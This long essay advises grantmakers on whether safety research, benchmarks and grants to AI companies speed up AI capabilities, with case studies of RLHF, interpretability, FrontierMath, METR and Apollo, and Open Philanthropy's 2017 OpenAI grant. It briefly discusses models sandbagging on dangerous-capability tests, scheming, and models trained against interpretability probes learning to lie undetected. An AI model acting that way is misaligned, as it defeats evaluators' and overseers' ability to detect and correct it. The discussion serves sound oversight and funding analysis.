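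Desai and colleagues also found that the way a benchmark is scored affects its correlations with other benchmarks. Benchmarks on which a language model grades free-form answers resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same topic did. Some of the overlap between safety and capability tests may come from a shared format, such as multiple choice, which makes a fixed cutoff like 40 percent hard to defend.

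Correlations can also change as more models are tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied benchmarks for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Across seven models, recognising that a record of an agent's actions was harmless appeared to trade off against refusing to carry out harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but this pattern disappeared across 18 models (+0.02). Models with more general knowledge tended to do better at ordinary tasks (+0.60), but general knowledge had no consistent relationship with safety. For avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, the correlation was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, likewise concludes that their capability and safety gains are only partly correlated, and that training aimed at safety helped more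 than general progress alone would predict.

A reviewer should check how many models each correlation in a proposal is based on, and give little weight to any correlation based on fewer than about twenty.

### The dispute over human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI began this work in 2017 as a step towards AI that does what people want. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in late 2022.

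In early 2023 Christiano defended the work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solution and seen where it fails, and that more ambitious methods use the same components. He also thought the acceleration was small, because few people work on safety, companies would have developed RLHF once it became valuable to them, and simpler methods such as imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He added that if safety researchers had held RLHF back, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then had to adjust more abruptly.

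One critic in the comments valued ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities and credited most of its success to RLHF. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their owners, and human feedback gave companies finer control over what a model would say. Christiano replied that the free, convenient chat interface mattered more, and that the public was only catching up with progress that had already happened. (The two also disagreed about how far ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward, with estimates ranging from one week to sixteen.)

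Another commenter argued that safety researchers' work on RLHF made no difference if companies would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner, so the work could have had an effect even if companies would eventually have developed RLHF themselves. He added that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. He was right on both points, but they make the timing of the benefits crucial. He conceded that most of the follow-up techniques didn't work well on models like GPT-3 and only began to work on later ones, so safety researchers might have lost little by waiting for others to develop RLHF.

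Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically after its release in February 2023, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The critic took this as evidence that companies couldn't sell a chatbot without the technique. Others thought Microsoft had done the training badly, since older models trained without RLHF didn't repeat themselves the way Bing did. The episode is only weak evidence for the critic's view, because it involves one product and a guess about how Microsoft made it.

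The relative-safety test would have flagged RLHF before any of this. In June 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences across many tasks can amount to making models more generally intelligent. The high figure for MT-Bench fits that warning, but it concerns how people measure preference, so it can't show how much RLHF sped up capabilities.

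A reviewer in 2017 could have foreseen that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), if it worked, would let developers build models that do what customers ask, and that companies would want this. Christiano was probably right that someone else would have developed RLHF anyway, which limits both the harm and the benefit of the work. Whether it was net-negative depends on how much earlier RLHF arrived and what safety researchers did with the extra time, and neither critics nor defenders of the work have shown that.

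### The dispute over interpretability

Interpretability researchers study a neural network's internal activity to find out how it produces its answers. What they learn could help them check whether a model is deceiving people. It could also help engineers find what to improve, come up with new designs or test changes faster.

The dispute became prominent in 2023 because of H3, a new language model design that drew on earlier interpretability work. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, concern about H3 helped start a wider debate over whether to publish interpretability research at all. Supporters of publishing pointed out that a hard problem needs many researchers who can read and criticise one another's work. People who wanted more restraint noted that most readers of a machine learning paper care more about performance than safety, and that nobody can take back a published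 idea.

H3 now looks like weak evidence of harm. A commenter in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* knew of no advance credited to interpretability that was still used in the most capable models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* says instead that long study of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to one another, has led to numerous fundamental improvements. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as interpretability. The studies of attention were often informal and relied on intuition, whereas a safety team is more likely to propose a structured search for the parts of a network that produce a behaviour. A reviewer should therefore judge a project by its proposed method, not by whether it is called interpretability.

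A good record so far is also limited evidence that future work will be harmless. Interpretability may have done little for capabilities because it hasn't yet explained much, in which case it will speed up capabilities more as its tools become useful for safety. A few findings probably account for most of the effect, so reviewers can infer little about a sixth paper from five harmless ones. The riskiest proposals seek basic insights into how networks store and process information, while finding another example of a known mechanism is much less risky.

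Since then the argument has moved on to training. Interpretability was mostly a way to inspect finished models, but Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes the company's plan to predict what a model would learn from each piece of data and intervene to change what it learns. *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast interview from The Cognitive Revolution, describes a first demonstration. Goodfire trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect made-up facts, and used the probe's output as a reward in further training. Fewer made-up facts would make a model both safer and easier to sell.

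Critics worry more about losing a safety tool than about the added capability. If training rewards a model whenever a lie detector doesn't flag its answers, the model may stop lying, or it may learn to lie in ways the detector misses. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* warns that optimising against such a tool eventually degrades it, but leaves open whether Goodfire's approach avoids the problem. Many critics want developers to keep interpretability tools out of training and reserve them for independent checks.

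*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (early 2026), whose author has a team at Google DeepMind, defends this research on the grounds that some goals are easier to express through a model's internals than through its behaviour. One example is that the model shouldn't behave well only because someone is watching. The author doubts that today's lie detectors are good enough to be worth protecting, and expects companies to avoid the technique for now because it would complicate their training systems. Nobody yet knows how much the technique damages researchers' ability to read a model. They may still be able to build a new probe after training against a fixed one, but repeatedly updating the probe during training may eventually make the model unreadable.

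In the comments, one person estimated that the engineering would take a few days at most. Another predicted that companies will adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it hides bad behaviour. If that is right, the experiments most worth funding are those that test whether this technique hides bad behaviour. A project to find the best way to improve a commercial model with it has a weaker case for funding, since a company could pay for that work.

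### Automating alignment research

Some applicants now want to build AI systems that do alignment research. Such a system has to propose ideas, write code, run experiments and interpret the results, and capabilities research requires the same skills.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested AI systems on fixing ten known failures and compared them with 28 people who each had at least a year of technical safety experience. The results cover only failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and may not extend to open-ended research. The study also tested whether the fixes damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. A grantmaker would also want to know how well the same automated researcher can improve those abilities when asked to.

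*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that automation could speed up both capabilities and safety research, but that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. An automated researcher makes the fastest progress where it can try something, get a score and try again, and capabilities research has plenty of trustworthy scores. Incentives also favour capabilities research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that fierce competition leads developers to put most of their human and AI labour into capabilities.

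Even research that only improves safety could speed up AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that difficulties with alignment may slow capabilities, because developers can't make full use of unsafe systems for automated research. Better alignment would remove that obstacle. This isn't a reason to refuse alignment research, since almost any successful alignment work would have the same effect.

Applicants who propose to automate safety research can make a good case that AI companies would automate capabilities research without them. The companies have strong reasons to do so and far more money than a grantee. If they do, safety research would fall further behind if people still did it by hand. This case is stronger for work that companies would neglect than for work they are already doing.

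Suppose a team wants $200,000 to build an agent that runs machine learning experiments more reliably, and plans to demonstrate it on resistance to jailbreaks. Nearly all of the agent would still work if the team replaced the jailbreak score with a mathematics score. AI companies would want such an agent and are probably building a better one, so the grant would either achieve little or help them. Another team wants the same amount to find out how often expert reviewers miss deliberate mistakes in alignment research written by AI. This study would mainly produce evidence about which safety results people can trust, and would lose most of its value if the goal changed to mathematics. Some of the findings would still be useful to companies, which also want to catch errors in automated work, but safety research depends more than capabilities research on checking results that no automatic score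 can settle.

Swapping the goal in this way is a quick test for any proposal to automate alignment research. If a project mixes safety and capabilities work, a grantmaker can often still support it by funding the safety-specific part and letting the team use an existing agent for the rest. A collection of automatically graded alignment tasks needs more thought, because developers can also train models on it.

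### How strict the test should be

Many safety researchers think a strict test would do more harm than good. They argue that developers won't adopt safety methods that make their products worse, and that researchers who avoid everything useful will lose touch with how companies build AI. Christiano expected that an alignment community would have trouble putting its ideas into practice if it deliberately avoided helping to make AI useful.

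Hendrycks and Mazeika partly agree. Their questionnaire also includes a question about whether the work would trade off strongly against capabilities or economic value, because developers under competitive pressure would then be unlikely to use it unless regulation forced them to. But a method can be attractive to developers without making models more capable. For example, more developers will use a monitoring system if it costs half as much to run, but it won't improve their models. The adoption argument justifies making safety methods cheap and convenient, but doesn't by itself justify an advance in reasoning or training efficiency.

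The other complaint is that a strict test would exclude much of the best research. If a funder refused everything that helps with any item on Hendrycks and Mazeika's list of general goals, it would turn down RLHF, most automated alignment research and any interpretability tool that helps engineers find faults. It would also reject many projects with trivial side effects. Supporters of a strict test reply that researchers can work on plenty of valuable problems without advancing capabilities much. Hendrycks and Mazeika rate honesty and the avoidance of power-seeking among the most neglected of these problems, and see no need for safety researchers to advance capabilities when so many other people already do.

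How much a funder loses by being strict therefore depends on what else it could support. A small fund with several good proposals for every one it can afford loses little by choosing those with small externalities. A funder that aims to cover the whole field would leave gaps that nobody else might fill, so it should accept some externality where the safety benefit is large and specific. Either way, the four questions work better as a reason to ask the applicant for more detail than as grounds for automatic refusal. An applicant who can name the most likely capabilities gain, estimate how soon others would find it and say which results would change the plan gives the reviewer much more useful information than one who says there is no risk.

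## Judging evaluation and benchmark projects

An evaluation organization tests what AI models can do and how they behave when they have a chance to cause harm. Its staff might ask a model to break into a practice computer network or to solve a machine learning problem that would take a human researcher a week. Evaluators often collect such tasks into benchmarks.

Funders pay for evaluations and benchmarks because governments and companies tie safety commitments to measured capabilities. Under an if-then commitment, a company promises to do something costly, such as pausing training or tightening security, if its models reach a stated level of capability. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments around the time of a 2024 summit in Seoul. In its 2025 call for capability evaluations, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, argued that if-then commitments suit people who disagree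 about how fast AI will advance, because a company only has to act once its model reaches the stated level. Someone has to be able to tell when that happens, and funders want outsiders to check because companies have reasons to play down the risks of their own models.

Evaluation projects are hard to screen because a good test of dangerous capabilities is usually a good test of capabilities in general, and developers want such tests too.

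### How a test can do harm

A developer tries many combinations of data, model design and training method, and a hard, reliable benchmark shows which ones helped, so the benchmark can become a target. How much it helps depends on how often the developer can use it. A company that has to send each finished model to an outside tester gets a few scores a year, but one that holds the questions and answers can score every small experiment. If a computer can grade the answers, the company can also train the model on the tasks by rewarding it for solving them.

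People who doubt this harm point out that companies already have a vast supply of hard problems and can afford to commission more. This argument is fair for ordinary subjects but weaker for tasks that take an expert several days and can still be scored reliably, because those are scarce and expensive to write.

Evaluators also have to draw out a model's full ability, which is called elicitation. If they ask a model once, without tools, and it fails, they have learned little about what a determined user could get from it. So they improve the prompts, train the model further, or build scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, just as a product team does. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call recommends an earlier study in which further training raised GPT-4's results by 26 percentage points. The call also invited research on how much performance improves with each extra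 dollar or hour spent on such enhancements, which would help evaluators decide when to retest a model but also help companies decide where to spend their money. A team can reduce the risk by publishing its score and keeping its best scaffolding private, although other researchers then can't fully repeat the test.

Striking evaluation results attract investment in AI as well as concern about it. Investors already pay for information about AI progress. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks this progress, lists Bridgewater Associates' AI division and Sequoia Capital Global Equities among its clients. Evaluators can't control who reads their results, so a minister may take AI more seriously after seeing a chart, while a fund manager may invest more in AI after seeing the same one.

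Finally, a favorable evaluation can make an unsafe company look credible. A model may pass because the test was too easy, because the evaluators had only a few days, or because it deliberately did badly on questions about dangerous skills (sandbagging). The company can still tell regulators that independent experts examined the model. This harm can occur without advancing capabilities, so the tests for capabilities externalities won't detect it.

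### What Open Philanthropy asked for

Open Philanthropy's first large call for proposals in this area, in November 2023, sought benchmarks for agents doing consequential real-world tasks. It offered $300,000 to $3 million per project and eventually paid out $25 million. Open Philanthropy said in the call that such benchmarks might accelerate dangerous AI, but that it thought the benefits were larger.

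Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, had first tested that judgement on other people out of concern about the unilateralist's curse, in which harmful projects happen too often because any one of several actors can go ahead alone, so the most optimistic one decides. Cotra described the plan to 47 senior people who had worked on catastrophic AI risk for years, and told them that the plan would probably bring superhuman AI closer. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. On first instinct, though, 11 of the 30 felt torn.

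Few funders have checked so carefully whether their colleagues would object. Still, Cotra chose the sample, 17 people didn't answer, and the respondents were judging an outline of a programme rather than particular grants. Some written answers are more useful than the totals. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, leaned positive but said his view depended on how much research on advanced agents the money would pay for. A $5 million training run on game environments seemed bad to him, but he thought runs under $1 million were probably fine. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had no idea whether the call would help. He expected evaluations to give false reassurance and saw no workable plan for responding once they found dangerous capabilities.

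The call excluded projects whose main aim was to build better agents. It allowed incidental improvements, because a benchmark needs some agent to produce the first scores. At least two of the grants went to professors who also develop agents. Princeton University received $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan. Open Philanthropy also recommended $547,452 to Carnegie Mellon University for Graham Neubig's benchmark of office work done on the web. Neubig had co-founded a company that builds an open-source software agent.

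People who build agents know which tasks are difficult for agents, and a funder can easily judge the quality of a finished benchmark. But the grant may also pay for equipment, students and ideas that go back into the agents. The exclusion covered only the project itself, so it couldn't address this. A reviewer could have asked each professor which parts of the work would be reused at the company or in the agent research.

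The 2025 call was narrower. According to Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, it offered $200,000 to $5 million per grant and covered benchmarks for catastrophic risks, the science of evaluation, and better access for outside evaluators. New benchmarks had to test agents on abilities such as automating AI research, attacking computer systems or undermining human oversight. The funder wanted tasks that would take world-class experts days, and preferred tests of specific dangerous skills, such as cyberattacks, to tests of general skills, such as programming.

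That preference probably limits the externality, since general skills are worth more to most customers. In the 2023 survey, Jonathan Uesato was similarly more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities than about tests of real-world usefulness. Automating AI research is the exception, because it is the first ability on the 2025 list and also the one that would speed up AI most. Under the earlier call, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,052,500 to the Algorithmic Research Group to measure how well agents could accelerate AI research.

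Several features that the two calls favoured are useful to both sides:

| Feature | What an evaluator gains | What a developer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take experts days | The test stays informative as models improve | A target that lasts for several generations of models |
| Partial credit or a continuous score | Warning before models fully succeed | A way to see whether a small change helped |
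| Feedback during the task | A better estimate of a model's full ability | A signal to train on |
| Compatibility with common testing software | Others can repeat the test | The company can run it at once |

The 2025 call required one safeguard, a private set of questions left out of the published benchmark. It addressed acceleration itself in only one line, which listed "avoiding turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets" among the topics on which it invited guidance. No criterion required applicants for benchmark money to avoid this, or to say how developers might use their tasks. Open Philanthropy may have thought the 2023 survey had settled the question, but a general conclusion in favour of benchmarks doesn't help a grantmaker choose between two of them.

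A critic commented under the announcement that companies' safety frameworks were themselves "safety-washing", and that nobody could base a decision on existing tests of hacking and machine learning engineering. The funder's representative replied that companies weren't the main audience, and that voluntary frameworks shouldn't govern the release of models in the long term. The representative added that the tests gave some evidence about catastrophic risks, but would have to become harder and more robust before anyone relied on them. This is a reasonable defence of the programme. If governments are the audience, each applicant should be able to tell a reviewer which office would use the result and which decision might change.

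### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI presented in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, for roughly $300 to $1,000 each. Epoch told them not to use shared online editors or email for their work, and had them sign confidentiality agreements. The best models at the time solved under 2 percent of the problems. Many contributors believed that no AI company would see the questions, and some thought they were helping to build a warning system.

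OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's math benchmark. On December 20, 2024, the company launched its o3 model and announced that the model had solved about 25 percent of the benchmark. Hours earlier, Epoch had added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. Four previous versions had no such line. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that the company's role only became known with the record score. Even then, Epoch didn't say who owned the problems or who could see them.

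A post on LessWrong raised the matter in January 2025, and Fortune (2025) wrote of "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Epoch AI then explained the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. It had the questions and solutions for all but a planned set of 50, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it couldn't share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

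The contract also required OpenAI's permission before Epoch could publicly name it as the sponsor. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but got it only shortly before the o3 launch. The contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch told only some of them. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, apologised and said it should have made openness with contributors a condition of the deal.

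Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Critics replied that nobody could check a verbal promise, and that a company can gain a lot from a test without training on it, by using the scores to choose between experiments. An OpenAI researcher said the company had done neither for o1 or o3, and that it had downloaded the problems long after fixing the training data and looked at o3's scores only after choosing the final version. The dates make this plausible, because Epoch started collecting problems only a few months before the launch, but the statement doesn't cover later models.

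Epoch published its own test of the public version of o3 on April 18, 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. The model scored about 10 percent. BusinessGhana noted that OpenAI hadn't necessarily lied, since its December results had also included a lower figure and the version it tested had more computing power than the one it released. Epoch suggested that better scaffolding or a different selection of problems might also explain the gap. So a reviewer can learn more from the lower score about how companies present results than about cheating.

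Better evidence comes from Tier 4, a later set of even harder problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems and that Epoch withheld the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, including five from the withheld set. It therefore solved 25 percent of the withheld problems and 11 percent of the rest. If OpenAI had trained on the solutions it had, one would expect the model to do better on those 28 problems. The comparison is rough because the model solved only eight problems, and it can't show whether OpenAI used the benchmark to guide its research.

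In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director promised that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks, offer AI companies equal access to them and name the funders before release. Existing arrangements changed less, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the problems, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The same page describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, and Epoch's client list shows that OpenAI paid for a data audit of FrontierMath that year.

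A newer benchmark avoids part of the problem. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 significant mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. AI systems must prove or disprove them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No sponsor can get the answers early because nobody has them. Companies can still use the problems as a target as often as they like.

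The FrontierMath deal clearly damaged trust. Some mathematicians would have refused to work for OpenAI, or would have asked for more money than they did from a nonprofit, and Epoch took that choice away from them. Whether the deal accelerated AI capabilities is much less certain. One outsider estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which OpenAI could easily have spent on a private one. If OpenAI would otherwise have done that, Epoch's involvement allowed the public to learn from the benchmark too. But OpenAI evidently thought it worth paying a group with Epoch's contacts and reputation, and Epoch's standing in AI safety may have helped it recruit the mathematicians.

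Open Philanthropy had given Epoch about $13.2 million, mostly as general support, before FrontierMath was announced. Screening only Epoch's research plans could have missed a contract with an AI company, so a funder of general support should ask about such contracts each year. Coefficient Giving has since given another $34.6 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026. There is a good case for continuing, because Epoch admitted the mistake and now lists its larger clients. But Epoch describes itself as neutral on whether advancing AI is good, and says it will take on work that advances AI if the main purpose is public understanding. It also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. A funder that has decided faster AI is harmful should weigh that neutrality as a disagreement, since Epoch has been quite open about it.

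### METR and Apollo Research

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) mainly measures whether AI agents can do long, difficult tasks without help, including AI research itself. It began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded. Christiano is married to Cotra, and for that reason the team couldn't apply to the 2023 call. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers don't want. Marius Hobbhahn, another co-founder of Epoch, left to set it up. (Besiroglu and three other Epoch employees later left to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.)

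METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Staff measure how long skilled people take on each task, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. It couldn't necessarily do half of anyone's job, because real work is messier than the test tasks and a 50 percent failure rate is often unacceptable.

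The measure is popular because it is easy to extrapolate. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a one-hour horizon becomes 16 hours after 28 months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew on METR's trend for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that the US Vice President read the scenario and took it seriously. METR's defenders see informing officials in this way as the purpose of evaluations. But an investor can extrapolate the same trend and conclude that the next model's developer will be able to sell a full day of skilled work, which is a reason to fund that developer sooner.

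Neither side can show which effect is larger. The warning loses some of its value if officials don't act on it, whereas investors readily act on good news. But investors have many other signs of progress, including what customers pay, while officials have few that don't come from the companies. A grant to METR therefore probably adds more to governments' knowledge than to investors'. METR's work is also getting harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming more difficult to measure as they grow. To keep up, METR will need longer and more realistic tasks, which would make better training material if they leaked.

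Apollo's tests carry less of that risk, because a company that wants a stronger model gains little from knowing when its model deceives people. The bigger danger is that the results make a model look worse or better than it is. Tests for scheming often give a model a strong goal and then put an obstacle in its way, so a reader may mistake behaviour in a contrived situation for a common fault. A developer that trains a model until it passes such a test may only have taught it to recognise the test. Apollo's defenders can reply that companies have little commercial reason to look for this behaviour, and that contrived situations are the safest place to find it. The 2025 call listed tests for scheming as an example of useful work. Hobbhahn also commented on drafts of the call, which is hard to avoid in a small field but should be on file if Apollo applies for funding.

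The most important objection to both organizations is that they make companies look safer than they are. METR's review of part of Anthropic's risk report, published in October 2026, is a good test of this objection. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

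METR published its reservations, which a captured evaluator would probably not have done. But Anthropic can truthfully say that METR agreed with its conclusion, and people who read only the headline won't learn about the reservations. An evaluator can reduce this problem by stating its main reservation in the same sentence as its verdict, and a funder can ask it to.

The review also shows the value of seeing what a company doesn't publish. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

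Embedded staff can find problems that a test of a finished model would miss, such as a safeguard that engineers routinely switch off. They may also grow friendly with the people they are assessing, or soften a report to keep their access. The comparison with banks makes Anthropic's arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank examiners have legal powers and METR is there by agreement. Philanthropic money helps because an evaluator that can pay its staff without the company's cooperation is in a better position to risk losing access.

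### Checks for evaluation applicants

FrontierMath and the embedded assessments suggest four checks. A reviewer should ask for the contracts, or at least the relevant clauses, because much of the trouble with FrontierMath came from terms that outsiders couldn't see.

| Check | What to ask | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the test items? | Which companies can see the questions, the solutions, or both, and how often can they run the test? | One developer has everything and can run it at will |
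| Who pays? | What income, free computing or shares does the applicant have from AI companies and their investors? | The applicant isn't allowed to name a sponsor |
| Who may veto publication? | Can a company block, delay or redact the results? | Delays have no time limit, or the company alone decides what is confidential |
| What stays private? | Which tasks, solutions and elicitation methods will the team publish? | The team hasn't thought about it |

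A company with access to the benchmark should agree in writing not to use the scores to steer its experiments, as well as not to train on the items. Even a fully private test passes through the company's computers whenever someone runs it on the company's model, so the applicant should use a service that doesn't keep the questions, if the company offers one.

Payment from a company needn't rule an applicant out, since companies have the models and often the best technical knowledge. But contributors and readers should know about the payment beforehand, and the applicant should be able to keep operating without it.

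Confidentiality agreements need particular attention when the evaluator tests models before release. Epoch hesitated to do such work in 2025 because it might not be able to share what it learned. A redaction clause is easier to accept if it lets the evaluator disclose that it removed something and roughly how much the omission affects the conclusion.

Keeping problems private also means that few people can check them, which may be one reason so many errors in FrontierMath lasted until 2026. Epoch has published twelve of the problems and tests models on the rest. An applicant could do the same and pay a few outside experts to check the private problems.

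Suppose a university team asks for $900,000 to write 150 AI research tasks, each of which would take an expert about three days. It plans to publish all of them, along with an automatic grader and the best agent it can build. The funder could offer the same money on the condition that the team publish only ten tasks, keep the other 140 private, offer testing to any company on the same terms, and publish scores but not the agent. Governments would lose very little. The team would lose some academic credit, because other researchers cite benchmarks they can download, but the funder could partly make up for this by paying for several years of testing. If the team insisted on releasing everything, the funder should usually refuse, because every developer could then use the tasks to train models in the skill most likely to speed up AI. Full release would matter much less for a test of whether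 models admit to having skipped part of a task.

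## Judging grants and investments in AI companies

An evaluator tries to stay independent of AI companies, but a funder may pay one directly in the hope of making it more careful. The four questions for research projects don't help much here, because a company that builds advanced AI will obviously spend much of the money on capabilities. The case for funding it depends on what the funder gets in return, usually a say in the company's decisions. The best-documented attempt to buy such influence is Open Philanthropy's March 2017 grant to OpenAI.

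### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million over three years. OpenAI could spend the money as it liked, and Open Philanthropy received no shares. OpenAI, founded in 2015, was then a nonprofit that mostly did research to advance the state of the art in AI. It had asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with its own proposal, which led to the grant. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to push for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

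Open Philanthropy thought general support would probably do some good, but said the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It wanted to be close to the few companies that employed top researchers and were trying to build transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did). OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. Such a company could give safety researchers somewhere to work and make their concerns respectable. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on risk.

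Open Philanthropy wrote on the page that it broadly expected progress in AI to benefit society, with some risks from accidents and misuse. It never treated faster progress as a harm. It came closest to raising a worry about OpenAI's own research when it discussed openness. OpenAI had launched with a promise to spread AI widely, but Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret.

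One of the three questions Open Philanthropy set for its later reviews was whether OpenAI was still among the leading research groups. By that measure, speeding up OpenAI's research would have made the grant look more successful. The measure makes some sense, since a board seat at a company that has fallen behind is of little use. But a funder whose plan depends on the company staying in the lead has more reason to estimate how much its money speeds up AI capabilities.

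On the page, Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely because of its technical advisers' views. It didn't state on the page whether Amodei and Christiano advised on this grant or recused themselves.

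### Criticism from the start

Within weeks, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (Hoffman, 2017) argued that the grant did harm whether or not OpenAI's research was leading towards superintelligence. If it was, OpenAI had turned DeepMind's comfortable lead into a race and was helping others join by publishing its results. If it wasn't, OpenAI was drawing money and attention away from people working on the real problem. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four safety organizations combined, and it would also take up Karnofsky's time.

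Readers objected that OpenAI and DeepMind weren't the only competitors. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had research groups older than OpenAI, and DeepMind's 2016 victory over a Go champion had probably done much more to start a race in Asia. Another reader thought researchers would take safety more seriously if it came from an organization that also did excellent technical work. These were fair points about 2017, though OpenAI became much more important afterwards. Hoffman wasn't entirely right either, because he had thought it more likely that the research would prove irrelevant to superintelligence.

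So the main risk was foreseeable, and people were publicly discussing it within weeks of the grant. A funder can't excuse leaving acceleration out of its reasoning by saying that nobody had thought of it.

Later critics added that the grant gave OpenAI credibility by associating it with the AI safety field, although Open Philanthropy had expected the company to make safety work respectable. With a well-known safety funder on its board, OpenAI could more easily persuade cautious researchers to join and outsiders to trust it. That credibility might matter more than the $30 million, particularly if it attracted talented staff.

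### Would OpenAI have managed without the money?

Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, rejected the charge of acceleration in comments on an online forum. After looking back at messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he put the chance that OpenAI wouldn't have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm somewhat before 2019 instead. Its other early donors might also have given more. He hoped the grant had even slowed things down.

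He was surely right that OpenAI would have existed without the money, since it had been running for more than a year. But most critics claimed only that the money let OpenAI do more research or get better terms from investors. One of them compared research to drawing balls from an urn. If each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract huge investment, the chance of at least one success in *n* experiments is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which rises as more money pays for more experiments. The table shows what another $30 million adds under these invented numbers.

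| Money available without the grant | Chance of a success | Chance with $30 million more | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 39.5% | 55.2% | 15.7 points |
| $100 million | 63.4% | 72.9% | 9.5 points |
| $300 million | 95.1% | 96.4% | 1.3 points |
| $1 billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | about 0.001 points |

The answer depends almost entirely on how much OpenAI could have raised elsewhere. Defenders of the grant pointed out that its founding donors had promised up to $1 billion. However, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) reports that Musk, the best known of those donors, gave about $38 million. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, so its budget was around $32 million. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of that, which makes the last row of the table hard to believe.

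The urn also leaves out defenders' argument that investors often back a research laboratory because they like its story and its smaller results, without waiting for a breakthrough. A shortage of money would then have led OpenAI to sell itself earlier or for less, rather than to stop. This is plausible, and it would make the grant's effect on research small, though not necessarily zero. An earlier for-profit arm might itself have sped up AI. The evidence shows at most that the grant gave OpenAI up to a year of extra money at its 2017 rate of spending, with an unknown effect on the pace of the field.

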